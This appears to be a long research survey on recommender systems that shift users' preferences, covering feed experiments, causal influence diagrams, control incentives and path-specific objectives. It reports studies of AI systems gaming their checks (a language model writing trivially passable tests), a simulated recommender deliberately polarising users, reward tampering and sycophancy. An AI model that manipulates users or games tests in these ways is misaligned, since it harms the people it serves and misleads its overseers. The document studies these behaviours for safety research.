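The effects are small, and some of the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Piccardi's 2.1 degrees runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true average could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Stray and colleagues pooled their five rankings, but only two of the five reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount individually. In both studies, the treatment and control groups all had ranked feeds, so the results estimate the effect of a platform ranking posts differently rather than a natural preference shift.

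### A chronological feed is another system

A chronological feed also shapes what people see, because it favours accounts that post often and draws on the accounts each user follows. Gauthier and colleagues collected posts from both of X's feeds for several hundred participants. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while entertainment accounts supplied 42% and 52%. The 0.12 SD effect is therefore the effect of one particular mixture of news, politics and entertainment relative to another. The same algorithm might have had a different effect if it had been compared with a different chronological feed.

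Huszár and colleagues note that Twitter's control group still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, so it wasn't free of algorithms either. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment. This violates the condition that each feed have only one version.

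*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes the closest real counterpart to Carroll's random recommender, an experiment on an Indian video platform it calls TipTop. The experiment replaced personalised feeds with randomly picked posts for 2 million users, with 6 million others as controls. It estimates the average effect of personalisation on behaviour, mainly on how people interact with toxic posts about minorities. Its records are the kind Carroll's method would need to estimate users' preferences, which the experiment doesn't measure directly.

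Researchers can also remove the whole platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. This comes closer to "without the system", but deactivation also removes friends' messages and everything else on the platform, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

### Old feeds leave traces

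Gauthier's unequal results suggest that removing an algorithm does not undo its effects. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People keep following these accounts after the algorithm is off, so the accounts' posts still appear in the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of participants who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not.

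Let A stand for a period on the algorithmic feed and C for a period on the chronological one, so that Y(CA) is the average outcome for people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed when the experiment began. Switching the algorithm on estimates Y(CA) − Y(CC), and switching it off estimates Y(AC) − Y(AA). But measuring how the algorithm has changed its long-standing users requires Y(AA) − Y(CC) for the same kind of people. If that change persists after the algorithm is switched off, Y(AC) will be close to Y(AA), and switching it off will appear to have no effect, however much the algorithm changed people.

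The experiment did include people who stayed on the algorithmic feed and people who stayed on the chronological one. But they had chosen their own starting feeds, so a difference between the groups might only reflect who prefers which feed. The same problem affects the comparison between switching on and switching off. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may contribute to it. Many users who started on the chronological feed had presumably seen the algorithmic one before, since it was X's default.

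Twitter's control group comes closer to providing Y(CC) for a comparable population. Twitter randomly assigned these users to the chronological timeline in 2016, or when they opened their accounts, and they never had the ranked version. Surveying the attitudes of the control and treatment groups could have estimated the accumulated effect of ranking the home timeline, at least for someone surrounded by users who still had the algorithm, but Huszár and colleagues measured only the reach of tweets.

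### The effects of other people's feeds

Someone with a chronological feed still sees what people with algorithmic feeds choose to share. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the assumption that one user's feed does not affect another's outcome, so their figures are not unbiased estimates of the effect of personalisation. They expect this spillover to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the true effect.

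Ranking may also change what people post. If an algorithm rewards outrage, politicians and journalists may write angrier posts, which would also appear in chronological feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta experiment could not measure this effect because it changed only some users' feeds. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because creators would have different incentives.

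"Without the system" can therefore mean a world in which one user has no algorithm or a world in which nobody does. The experiments in the table give evidence about the first. Estimating the second would require turning the algorithm off for whole communities that have little contact with each other, and such communities may be hard to find on a global platform. Carroll's simulation avoided this problem because each simulated user responded only to her own feed.

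### Stated attitudes and latent preferences

In the formal models, preferences are the values someone places on each kind of item, and a survey about political parties doesn't measure those. A user might become far more interested in political videos without changing how they feel about either party. Results also vary with the question. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found changes in policy priorities and in opinions about the war in Ukraine, but none in partisanship or affective polarization. A null result on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that a user's preferences, in Carroll's sense, stayed the same.

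The change is also harder to measure because momentary reactions may not last. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people inside their feeds, those who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that political tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm left readers with worse feelings about the other side than chronological tweets did. The study measured those feelings right after each tweet, so they may not have lasted.

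Clicks are closer to the formal models, but they depend on what the feed offers as well as on what the user wants. If an algorithm finds better videos, engagement rises even when nobody's preferences change. An experiment could separate the two by showing both groups the same slate of items at the end and comparing their choices. With a choice model like Carroll's, any systematic difference would indicate that the groups' preferences differ.

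### Why an average can't identify the person who changed

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show who had changed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a test of an old and a new version of a product in which half the users of each version click. The averages would be the same whether the new version affected nobody or turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

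In Gauthier's data, among users who started on the chronological feed, 19.6% of those who stayed there considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Ignoring sampling error, the switch must have brought at least 5.6% of people to this view. At the other extreme, it could have brought 25.2% to the view and led 19.6% to abandon it. That much movement in both directions is unlikely, but the two percentages don't rule it out. For the same reason, the null results on Facebook don't show that nobody's attitudes changed.

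This is an obstacle to measuring *D*, Carroll's gap between induced and safe preferences. Suppose that without a recommender, half of a group would care only about music and the other half only about politics. With the recommender, the group is still split evenly, and everyone picks items that match her current preferences. If the recommender changed nobody, each pick is worth 1 by both current and natural preferences, so *D* is 0. If it swapped the two halves' interests, each pick is worth 1 by current preferences and 0 by natural ones, so *D* is 1 at every step. An experiment would record identical results in both cases. Calculating *D* requires both the item a person picks with the recommender and the preferences she would have had without it, and no participant can supply both.

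Kallus shows how knowing more about people beforehand narrows the range of possible answers. If researchers had recorded everyone's tastes at the start, they would see that music lovers stayed music lovers in the control group and switched to politics in the other. But two users with the same recorded history can still respond in opposite ways, so a range usually remains. Getting a single figure for one user requires a model of how preferences change, such as the one Carroll and colleagues trained, and an experiment can check that model's predictions only for groups.

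## When does a system gain from changing its user?

The toy recommender gets 1.4 expected clicks if it leaves its user absorbed in one topic and 1.2 if it leaves her interests broad. We don't need to know what she would have become on her own to see that it gains from changing her. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of reasoning into a definition and provides a test that often requires only a diagram of the system and its surroundings.

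### Drawing a decision as a graph

The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*. Its decision nodes are the choices the system makes, its utility nodes are the quantities that training tries to increase, and its structure nodes are the other variables that matter. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second, and arrows never form a loop. An arrow into a decision means the system can observe that variable before it chooses.

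In the toy example, the decision is which item to show first. The user's interests afterwards are a structure node, and the two clicks are utility nodes. Arrows run from the item to the first click, from the item to her interests, and from her interests to the second click. No arrow runs from the first click to her interests, because item N affects her interests whether or not she clicks on it.

The *structural functions* specify how large these effects are, which the graph doesn't show. Every node except the decision has a function that calculates its value from the nodes with arrows into it and its own random input. For the second click, the random input could be the roll of a ten-sided die. The user clicks on a roll of 6 or less if her interests are broad, and on 9 or less if she is absorbed. All the chance in the model comes from these random inputs. The decision has no function until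 someone supplies a policy.

In this model, an intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value, which can come from a different scenario. For example, the recommender can show N while the user has the interests she would have had after G. Nobody could do this to a real person, but in the model we can calculate her interests under G and use them in the calculation for N. This distinguishes between what the recommender gains by changing her interests with N and what it gains directly from showing N.

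### The control incentive

Let *X* be a variable such as the user's interests, and let *X*(*d*) be the value it would have had if the system had made decision *d*. Let *U* be the system's total score, and *U*(*X*(*d*)) the score when the system acts as it normally would but *X* takes the value *X*(*d*). Finally, let *o* be whatever the system observes before deciding. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over *X*, or control incentive for short, if under every optimal policy

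E[*U*(*X*(*d*)) | *o*] ≠ E[*U* | *o*]

for some decision *d*. In words, the system would expect a different score if it could choose its effect on *X* separately from all its other effects.

The toy recommender's optimal policy is to show N, which gets 1.4 clicks. If it shows N but the user's interests stay as G would have left them, it gets only 1.1, so it has a control incentive over her interests.

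| Item shown | Interests as if she had seen | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| N | N | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| N | G | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| G | N | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 |
| G | G | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

The recommender gains 0.3 clicks from absorbing her, which is the difference between the first two rows. N is the worse item in itself, and the recommender shows it only for its effect on her.

One can often rule out a control incentive from the graph alone, without doing the arithmetic. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows a control incentive over *X* exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, the decision can't affect *X*. If no path leads from *X* to a utility node, changing *X* can't affect the score. Conversely, if the full path exists, some choice of structural functions produces an incentive.

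The real system may have different functions, though. If an absorbed user clicked the second item with probability 0.6, like everyone else, the path would remain but the incentive would disappear. So the graph alone can rule out a control incentive but can't show that one exists.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gave an earlier, broader definition. Under it, a variable qualified whenever the system would score better if it could set that variable directly. This included variables the system cannot affect, such as the opinions a user held before her first visit. The 2021 definition excludes them by requiring that the system's decision can affect the variable.

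### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans applied the path criterion to recommenders that learn by reinforcement learning. These recommenders typically keep a record of each user's recent clicks and receive reward for new ones. In a graph with only the recommendations, the record and the reward, every path from the recommendations to the reward runs through the record. This is harmless, since a recommender is supposed to produce records full of successful recommendations.

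Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this graph leaves out the user's interests. Suppose Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a platform, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics, so the next click must depend on something outside the record. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a node for the user's interests, and an arrow into it from earlier recommendations, since what people read can change what interests them. The graph now has a path from a recommendation, through the user's later interests, to later clicks.

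They call the use of this path *user tampering*. It is *learnable* if the recommender can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's interests. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what a recommender trained the same way would recommend if its training had taken place in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests. This definition also uses a baseline, but the baseline is another recommender, which a developer could train in simulation.

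In Kasirzadeh and Evans's own simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. A "moderate left" user began with chances of 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two kinds of right-wing user mirrored these, and a centrist user had a 40% chance of clicking on a centrist article and a 20% chance for any other. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the other side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

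The recommender's only inputs were how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The researchers chose the basic version over the neural-network version common in industry because the basic version provably converges on the best policy.

They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each kind of user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist articles, apparently to identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists roughly what they already liked. The same three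 phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in training.

A much cruder recommender earned a similar total reward. It picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept settling on the tampering policy even though a safer one did about as well. The result also suggests that the recommender gained little from tampering. The comparison is imperfect, though, because about three of the cruder recommender's ten random picks would have come from the opposing side and polarised the user by accident.

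Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the experiment is evidence about the learner and not about audiences. It shows that a standard algorithm can discover such a rule from click counts alone and build a multi-stage plan around it. They inferred exploitation from the order of the recommendations and did not train the comparison recommender their definition requires. The inference is reasonable, because it is hard to see why else a recommender would show right-wing articles to someone it had just identified as left-wing.

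### How far ahead the system looks

If training counts only the first click, the path through the user's interests no longer reaches the toy recommender's utility, and the control incentive disappears. If the second click has any weight, the incentive returns, even when the weight is too small to change the best policy. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the best policy is still to show G, which earns 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72. Showing G to a user who had somehow become absorbed would earn 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78. Because the two values differ, the recommender has a control incentive over the user's interests, even though it would not gain by changing them.

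Researchers have disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reconciles their views by separating three effects. One is that a longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a change that takes ten steps to bring about can't arise in training that looks ahead only five. Another is that a longer horizon gives later gains time to outweigh an initial loss. In the paper's example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He dislikes the first item, so the system loses 100 points, but he values each later one at 100 points. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so the system gains from the influence only if its horizon is at least three steps.

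A theorem in the paper generalises this example. It concerns a person whose preferences can change permanently, but only if the system takes a particular action. Suppose each step is scored by the preferences she has at the time, and the system can earn more per step in the long run after the change than it ever could without it. Then, for any long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes her preferences, because the gain at every later step outweighs the one-time loss from causing the change. In the toy example, if the absorbed user stays absorbed, showing N loses 0.1 clicks once and gains 0.3 at each step after that. The theorem gives no length for the horizon, and it doesn't cover preferences that can drift back.

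The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can also make the system account for engagement that its influence loses later. The paper's example is clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes the user lose faith in the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she clicks on a clickbait item with probability 0.8 and on an ordinary one with probability 0.6. She then clicks on the next item with probability 0.6 if she still trusts the feed and 0.3 if she doesn't. A system that counts only the first click shows her clickbait, but one that counts both clicks shows her the ordinary item, because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 is more than 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

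By the paper's definition, a system has an incentive to influence a person if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would under an inaction policy. The clickbait example also shows that even a one-step system can have this incentive. The paper calls its definition broader than those based on diagrams, and it covers side effects that they leave out. By Everitt's definition, the one-step system has no control incentive over the user's trust, even though it damages that trust, because trust affects only a click that the system doesn't count. The two-step system does have a control incentive, since the ordinary item would earn 0.9 instead of 1.2 if her trust were gone, and this incentive leads it to protect her trust. The two-step system would even count as exploiting user tampering, because it would show her clickbait in a world where nothing could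 damage her trust.

A one-step system can also have a control incentive in Everitt's sense if it changes the user before she clicks, so shortening the horizon doesn't remove this incentive. In Everitt and colleagues' example of a recommender, the posts affect the user's opinions, which then affect her clicks. They suggest that posts which stir up strong emotions might earn more clicks because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

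*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses control incentives to compare short and long horizons in the training of AI agents. Its method adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later to the action's immediate reward. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the actual results. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent control incentives over all later states and rewards, while its method limits these incentives to the current step.

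In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, but their short-sighted method did not. An agent trained with this method still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. They also point out that the method can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn approval.

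Companies continue to optimize recommendations over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) studies recommendations of Pinterest posts, called Pins. Its ideal objective is whether a user returns or stays active within a set period after a recommendation.

Such distant rewards can be hard to learn from. In the simulated conversations of *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), training a chatbot directly on predicted long-term retention raised predicted retention less than half as much as training on a mixture of more immediate signals. In the same simulations, rewarding only agreement with the user, a form of sycophancy, achieved 95% of the mixture's improvement.

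### What the graph leaves to the modeller

A control incentive describes what would matter to an optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues note that a real system may not act on it if the system has limited data, insufficient training or low capacity. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which tries to build incentives into personal AI agents, calls Everitt's analysis descriptive and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the control incentive from intent, which depends on why the system chose its policy.

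Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion doesn't show how strong an incentive is and that it requires knowledge of the causal relationships. They argue that these relationships often follow from the system's design, but this is much less true of the user's mind than of the data a recommender receives and what it is rewarded for. If a modeller leaves out the user's interests, as in the first graph that Kasirzadeh and Evans considered, the worrying path disappears from the analysis even though the recommender hasn't changed. If a modeller combines the user's interests, mood and clicks into a single node called "response", the analysis finds an incentive to influence the user's response, which every recommender is meant to have.

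No rule determines the right set of nodes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one can cleanly separate a person's preferences from her beliefs, or either from the AI system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that where an agent ends and its environment begins depends on a choice of boundary. It also describes cases in which an agent appears under one plausible set of causal variables but not under another. For example, the list of accounts that someone follows on X could be part of her, as a record of what she cares about, or part of the platform, as a setting that determines her feed. If the algorithm got her to add accounts to the list, a graph that counts the list as part of her shows a change in the person, while a graph that counts it as part of the platform shows a change in the software.

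Perhaps one could recover the causal model from the system instead of drawing it by hand. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. Such an agent's policy must contain enough information to calculate how its environment responds to its actions. If the environment includes people, that would include how they change in response. But the theorem doesn't apply to a recommender that has only pursued clicks. And one can't work out both the goal and the model from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two would produce the same actions.

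In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work applying these diagrams to language models. Besides the experiments in *MONA*, there is now *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), in which a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own decision, acts on it and revises it as it learns more. People can then inspect how the agent represents the situation, but the agent they are examining chooses which nodes to include.

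### A tutor with the same incentive

Suppose the toy recommender is instead a tutoring program whose reward is the number of correct answers. Item G is an easy exercise that the student gets right with probability 0.6 and learns nothing from. Item N is a harder one that she gets right with probability 0.5, but working through it teaches her the method, which raises her probability of answering the next question correctly from 0.6 to 0.9.

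The graph and all the numbers are the same as before. The tutor does best by showing N, which earns 1.4 correct answers, but would earn only 1.1 if the exercise left her understanding unchanged. It therefore has a control incentive over what she understands, as strong as the recommender's incentive over what its user cares about. Most people would want the tutor to act on that incentive. Any definition that uses only the graph and the numbers has to treat the two systems alike.

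Someone has to decide which variables a system may use as a means to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) leaves this decision to the designer, who marks some variables as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to harm them by deliberate action. The paper suggests a person's political beliefs as a possible example. A student's grasp of fractions is presumably not delicate, so a tutoring system could be allowed to improve it as a means to its reward.

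## Can a system be trained to ignore its effect on the user?

The toy recommender is rewarded only for clicks, but it gets more of them by changing its user's interests. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues propose still rewarding clicks during training but scoring each action as though it had no effect on the user's interests.

### Delicate and stable states

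Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a delicate state might be *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The system may be able to disable the reward if the state is the program that computes it. The law may forbid the reward, such as one for deliberately moving a market price. Or the designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

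Removing the incentive to control a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press in the right places but survives rough handling. It suggests that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and face influences from many directions, but it does not test this hypothesis. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, although one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that it isn't.

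### Counting only some of an action's effects

The method relies on *path-specific effects*, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. Normally, the effect of choosing an action *a* instead of a default action *d* spreads along every arrow in the causal graph. A path-specific effect spreads only along selected arrows. Along the others, variables respond as if the system had chosen *d*.

Let *Z* be the delicate state and *Z*(*d*) the values it would take after the default action. The *path-specific objective* for *a* is, apart from a constant that is the same for every action,

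E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*d*))],

the expected total reward if the system does *a* while the delicate state develops as it would have after *d*. When there are several steps, the designer also has to assume a policy for the later actions.

The method cuts the direct arrow from the action to the delicate state. It also cuts the arrows into the delicate state from the rest of the state, which the paper calls *robust*, because an action can affect the delicate state indirectly. For example, a recommender might keep someone in the app for longer, and the extra hours might change her interests. With all these arrows cut, no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the reward, so the graph used in training allows no control incentive over the delicate state, although the system's actions still affect the user in the real world.

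In the toy example, suppose the default is to show G, which leaves the user's interests broad. With her interests held at "broad", G scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and N scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the trained system shows G. Its real expected clicks fall from 1.4 to 1.2. The system can still observe what the user likes and respond to it.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to fix the delicate state. This table shows the scores when each is applied to the toy recommender, using invented numbers.

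| Method | User's interests during scoring | G | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | As they would develop under a trusted policy, here one that shows G or N at random | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| State baseline | As they usually develop, here with a 10% chance that she becomes absorbed | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Fixed state | As they are now, broad | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The policy baseline is the most principled, but the designer has to simulate the whole system to use it. It is the baseline Carroll and colleagues used for natural preference shifts when the trusted policy is a random recommender. A state baseline requires only a rule for how the user's interests usually change. A fixed state requires only a record of those interests, and it works best if they would not have changed much anyway.

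G scores 0.1 higher than N in every row because the second click adds the same amount to both. The choice of baseline affects the decision only when the delicate state changes how actions compare.

With any method, the fixed values must not depend on the action that training is scoring, or the control incentive returns. They should also not depend on the policy the system is still learning, because the usual guarantees that training will settle on a best policy would no longer apply. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes what can happen when they do, developing an idea from Chris Olah in which the ignored variable takes the values that the system's own behaviour produces.

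In one of Taylor's examples, a machine has a shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, the machine earns a point per paperclip, and if somebody does, it earns 10 points for having shut down immediately. Making 10 paperclips causes someone to press the button, while shutting down immediately means nobody does. If the machine makes the paperclips, it would have scored higher by shutting down, with the button held at "pressed". But if it shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and it would have scored higher by making paperclips. No available action is best given the button state it causes, and the only solution is to choose between these two at random, with equal probability.

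### Barging past someone

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path takes too long. The short path is quick, but a person is standing on it beside a river, and the agent can knock them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
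| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it sees no gain in barging, takes the long way and gets 1. To check this against what the designers want, the paper also scores both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which neither agent saw in training. The ordinary agent then gets 10 − 11 = −1, and the path-specific agent still gets 1. In a case this simple, the designers could have trained with that penalty from the start, but they can't write one for a state that is truly subtle.

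Now suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, and it accidentally barges the person into the river. The agent treats the person's position as fixed at its current value, "river", so the short way is worth 10 and the agent takes it. Its average reward with such accidents is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. An agent that never took the short way would do worse on the penalised score, since it would have the same accidents without the benefit of the cleared path.

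The paper describes this adaptability as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to the world without using the person as a means. But the objective would also give the agent no reason to pull the person out, even if it could. Similarly, a recommender that always held users' interests at their current values would adapt to a user it had accidentally radicalised, but would have no incentive to reverse the change.

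The baseline matters here, unlike in the toy recommender. If the designer chose barging as the default action, training would score the short route as though the person were already in the water. The agent would then keep trying the short route while someone was still standing on it.

### A simulated platform

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on recommendations using a simulation that Krueger and colleagues built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty, which determines how often its users visit. Users become more loyal when the recommender shows them an article they like. Whether or not they like it, their interest in that type of article rises, and their other interests shrink to compensate.

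Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. Twenty of them learn in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and every 10 steps copies of the most accurate recommenders replace the least accurate. This replacement can favour recommenders that have made their users more predictable, even though the networks learn only from immediate clicks. In the original experiments, this caused extra drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The others apparently predicted clicks too poorly to benefit from changing their users.

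Farquhar's group treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may try to earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy. For the fixed state, they calculated this score as though users still had their original interests. For the policy baseline, they used the interests users would have developed under random recommendations. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly stronger at every step.

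The researchers ran the simulation with 100 random seeds for 2,000 steps each. All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the others. Accuracy and the change in loyalty stayed about the same, as intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

Users' interests still drifted, however. Some drift occurred even when recommendations were random, because of the rule that users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender also shows the same topics repeatedly, which causes more drift even if it has no incentive to cause any. In the paper's terms, these users' interests are unstable, so removing the control incentive is not enough to protect them. The experiment does not show whether the remaining drift was bad for users, because the researchers had no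 independent measure of which interests would be good for them.

### Why rotating the recommenders failed

Krueger and colleagues had tried a different solution, called *context swapping*. The recommenders rotate through the copies of the platform, moving to a new one at every step. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, the next one to arrive gets most of the benefit. With enough copies, no recommender returns to the same users before the next round of replacement.

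Context swapping had worked in a simpler test based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each learner plays against its own previous move. A learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. Learners trained only on immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, but they often did when the researchers repeatedly copied the best performers in a large population. With context swapping, the point goes to whichever learner comes next, so a cooperator raises its competitor's score instead of its own. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without copying. The main exception was small populations with very frequent copying, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

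On the simulated platform, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift caused by copying the best recommenders. The copies of the platform started with identical users, but those users diverged as different recommenders changed them. Krueger and colleagues point out that the best recommendations for one copy might then be wrong for another.

When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, drift was lower at first, but only because the constantly changing audiences slowed learning. Later, the variety kept the recommenders from overfitting to one audience, which made them more accurate, and greater accuracy led to more drift. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted version of a policy baseline, with two flaws. First, the recommenders eventually return to the same copies, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Second, the audience used for comparison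 has its own history, whereas a proper baseline would start each comparison from the user's current state.

### Protecting the reward itself

The same framework covers several earlier proposals against *reward tampering*, in which a system raises its reward by interfering with the process that computes it. That process is the delicate state. One proposal, a fixed-state baseline, has the system evaluate future events by its current reward function, even if its actions would change that function. Another, a policy baseline, uses the reward function that would have resulted from a different policy. In *decoupled approval*, a method by Uesato and co-authors, the system receives feedback on a different action from the one it takes, so it can't improve the feedback on an action by taking it.

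Everitt and colleagues propose protecting a user's preferences in the same way. The designer trains a model of those preferences, freezes it and rewards the recommender according to the frozen model.

All these methods assume that the protected state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues note that the earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. They think it may be reasonable for a reward program that designers can isolate. It may also hold for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures.

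### Changing the user by accident

Adding a third item, V, makes the user in the toy example unstable. V is a gripping video that she clicks on with probability 0.7, and seeing it leaves her absorbed in a single topic. With her interests held at "broad", V scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, more than the 1.2 for G. The path-specific recommender therefore shows V to get the first click, and she becomes absorbed anyway. A recommender trained on all its clicks would also show V, with a score of 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so the new objective makes no difference to her.

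In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that this is likely whenever the protected variable is correlated with something the system is still rewarded for. In their example, a system chooses an opponent for a new player of a mobile game. The game sells two equally good swords, a plain one and an expensive one with sparkles and sound effects. If the player loses to someone with the expensive sword, she may think the sword was why she lost and buy one.

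A designer could protect the player's opinion of the swords by scoring each match as though that opinion had not changed. But a match also teaches her how to play, which can lead to purchases too. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if what she learns about the game is correlated with how she ranks the swords, the system can learn to behave just as if it were trying to manipulate her ranking.

Researchers who developed the theory of control incentives agreed that a system with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader *impact incentive*, which covers influence on a variable whether it helps the system or is just a side effect.

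Another reply to Armstrong and Gorman shows that the method is most useful against influence that lowers a system's reward at first but raises it later. In the example, a system plans a series of five suggested posts, and a user who does not click on one leaves the site. Each post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A post about pandas has only a 40% chance, but anyone who clicks on one becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get 0.4 × 5 = 2 expected clicks, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. If training holds the user's opinion of pandas fixed, the panda posts score only about 0.66, and the system chooses cats. The method does little against content that changes people and is also the most attractive from the start.

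### What experiments can't identify

To train on a path-specific objective, the designer has to estimate how a user would behave if one action determined her interests and another determined everything else. Experiments may be enough to estimate this for a single step, but generally not for several. The difficulty arises when an action affects part of the robust state that then affects the reward along two paths, only one of which the objective counts.

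Suppose items A and B each keep half of users in the app for a long session. Long sessions leave users absorbed, and a user clicks on the next item only if she has had a long session and is absorbed. Session length is part of the robust state, so its direct effect on clicks counts, but its effect through the user's interests does not. With A as the default, the score for B is the proportion of users who would click if B determined their session length and A determined their interests. The score is 0.5 if the same people have long sessions with either item, and 0 if A holds one half of the users and B holds the other. A randomised experiment can't distinguish these cases, because each person sees only one of the items first.

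In a simulation, the designer can find the answer by running the same user twice with the same random inputs. Otherwise, the designer has to assume something about how the two outcomes are related. Assuming they are independent, for example, gives a score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such estimates can be wrong, but point out that an inaccurate estimate still removes the control incentive, provided the fixed values do not depend on the action.

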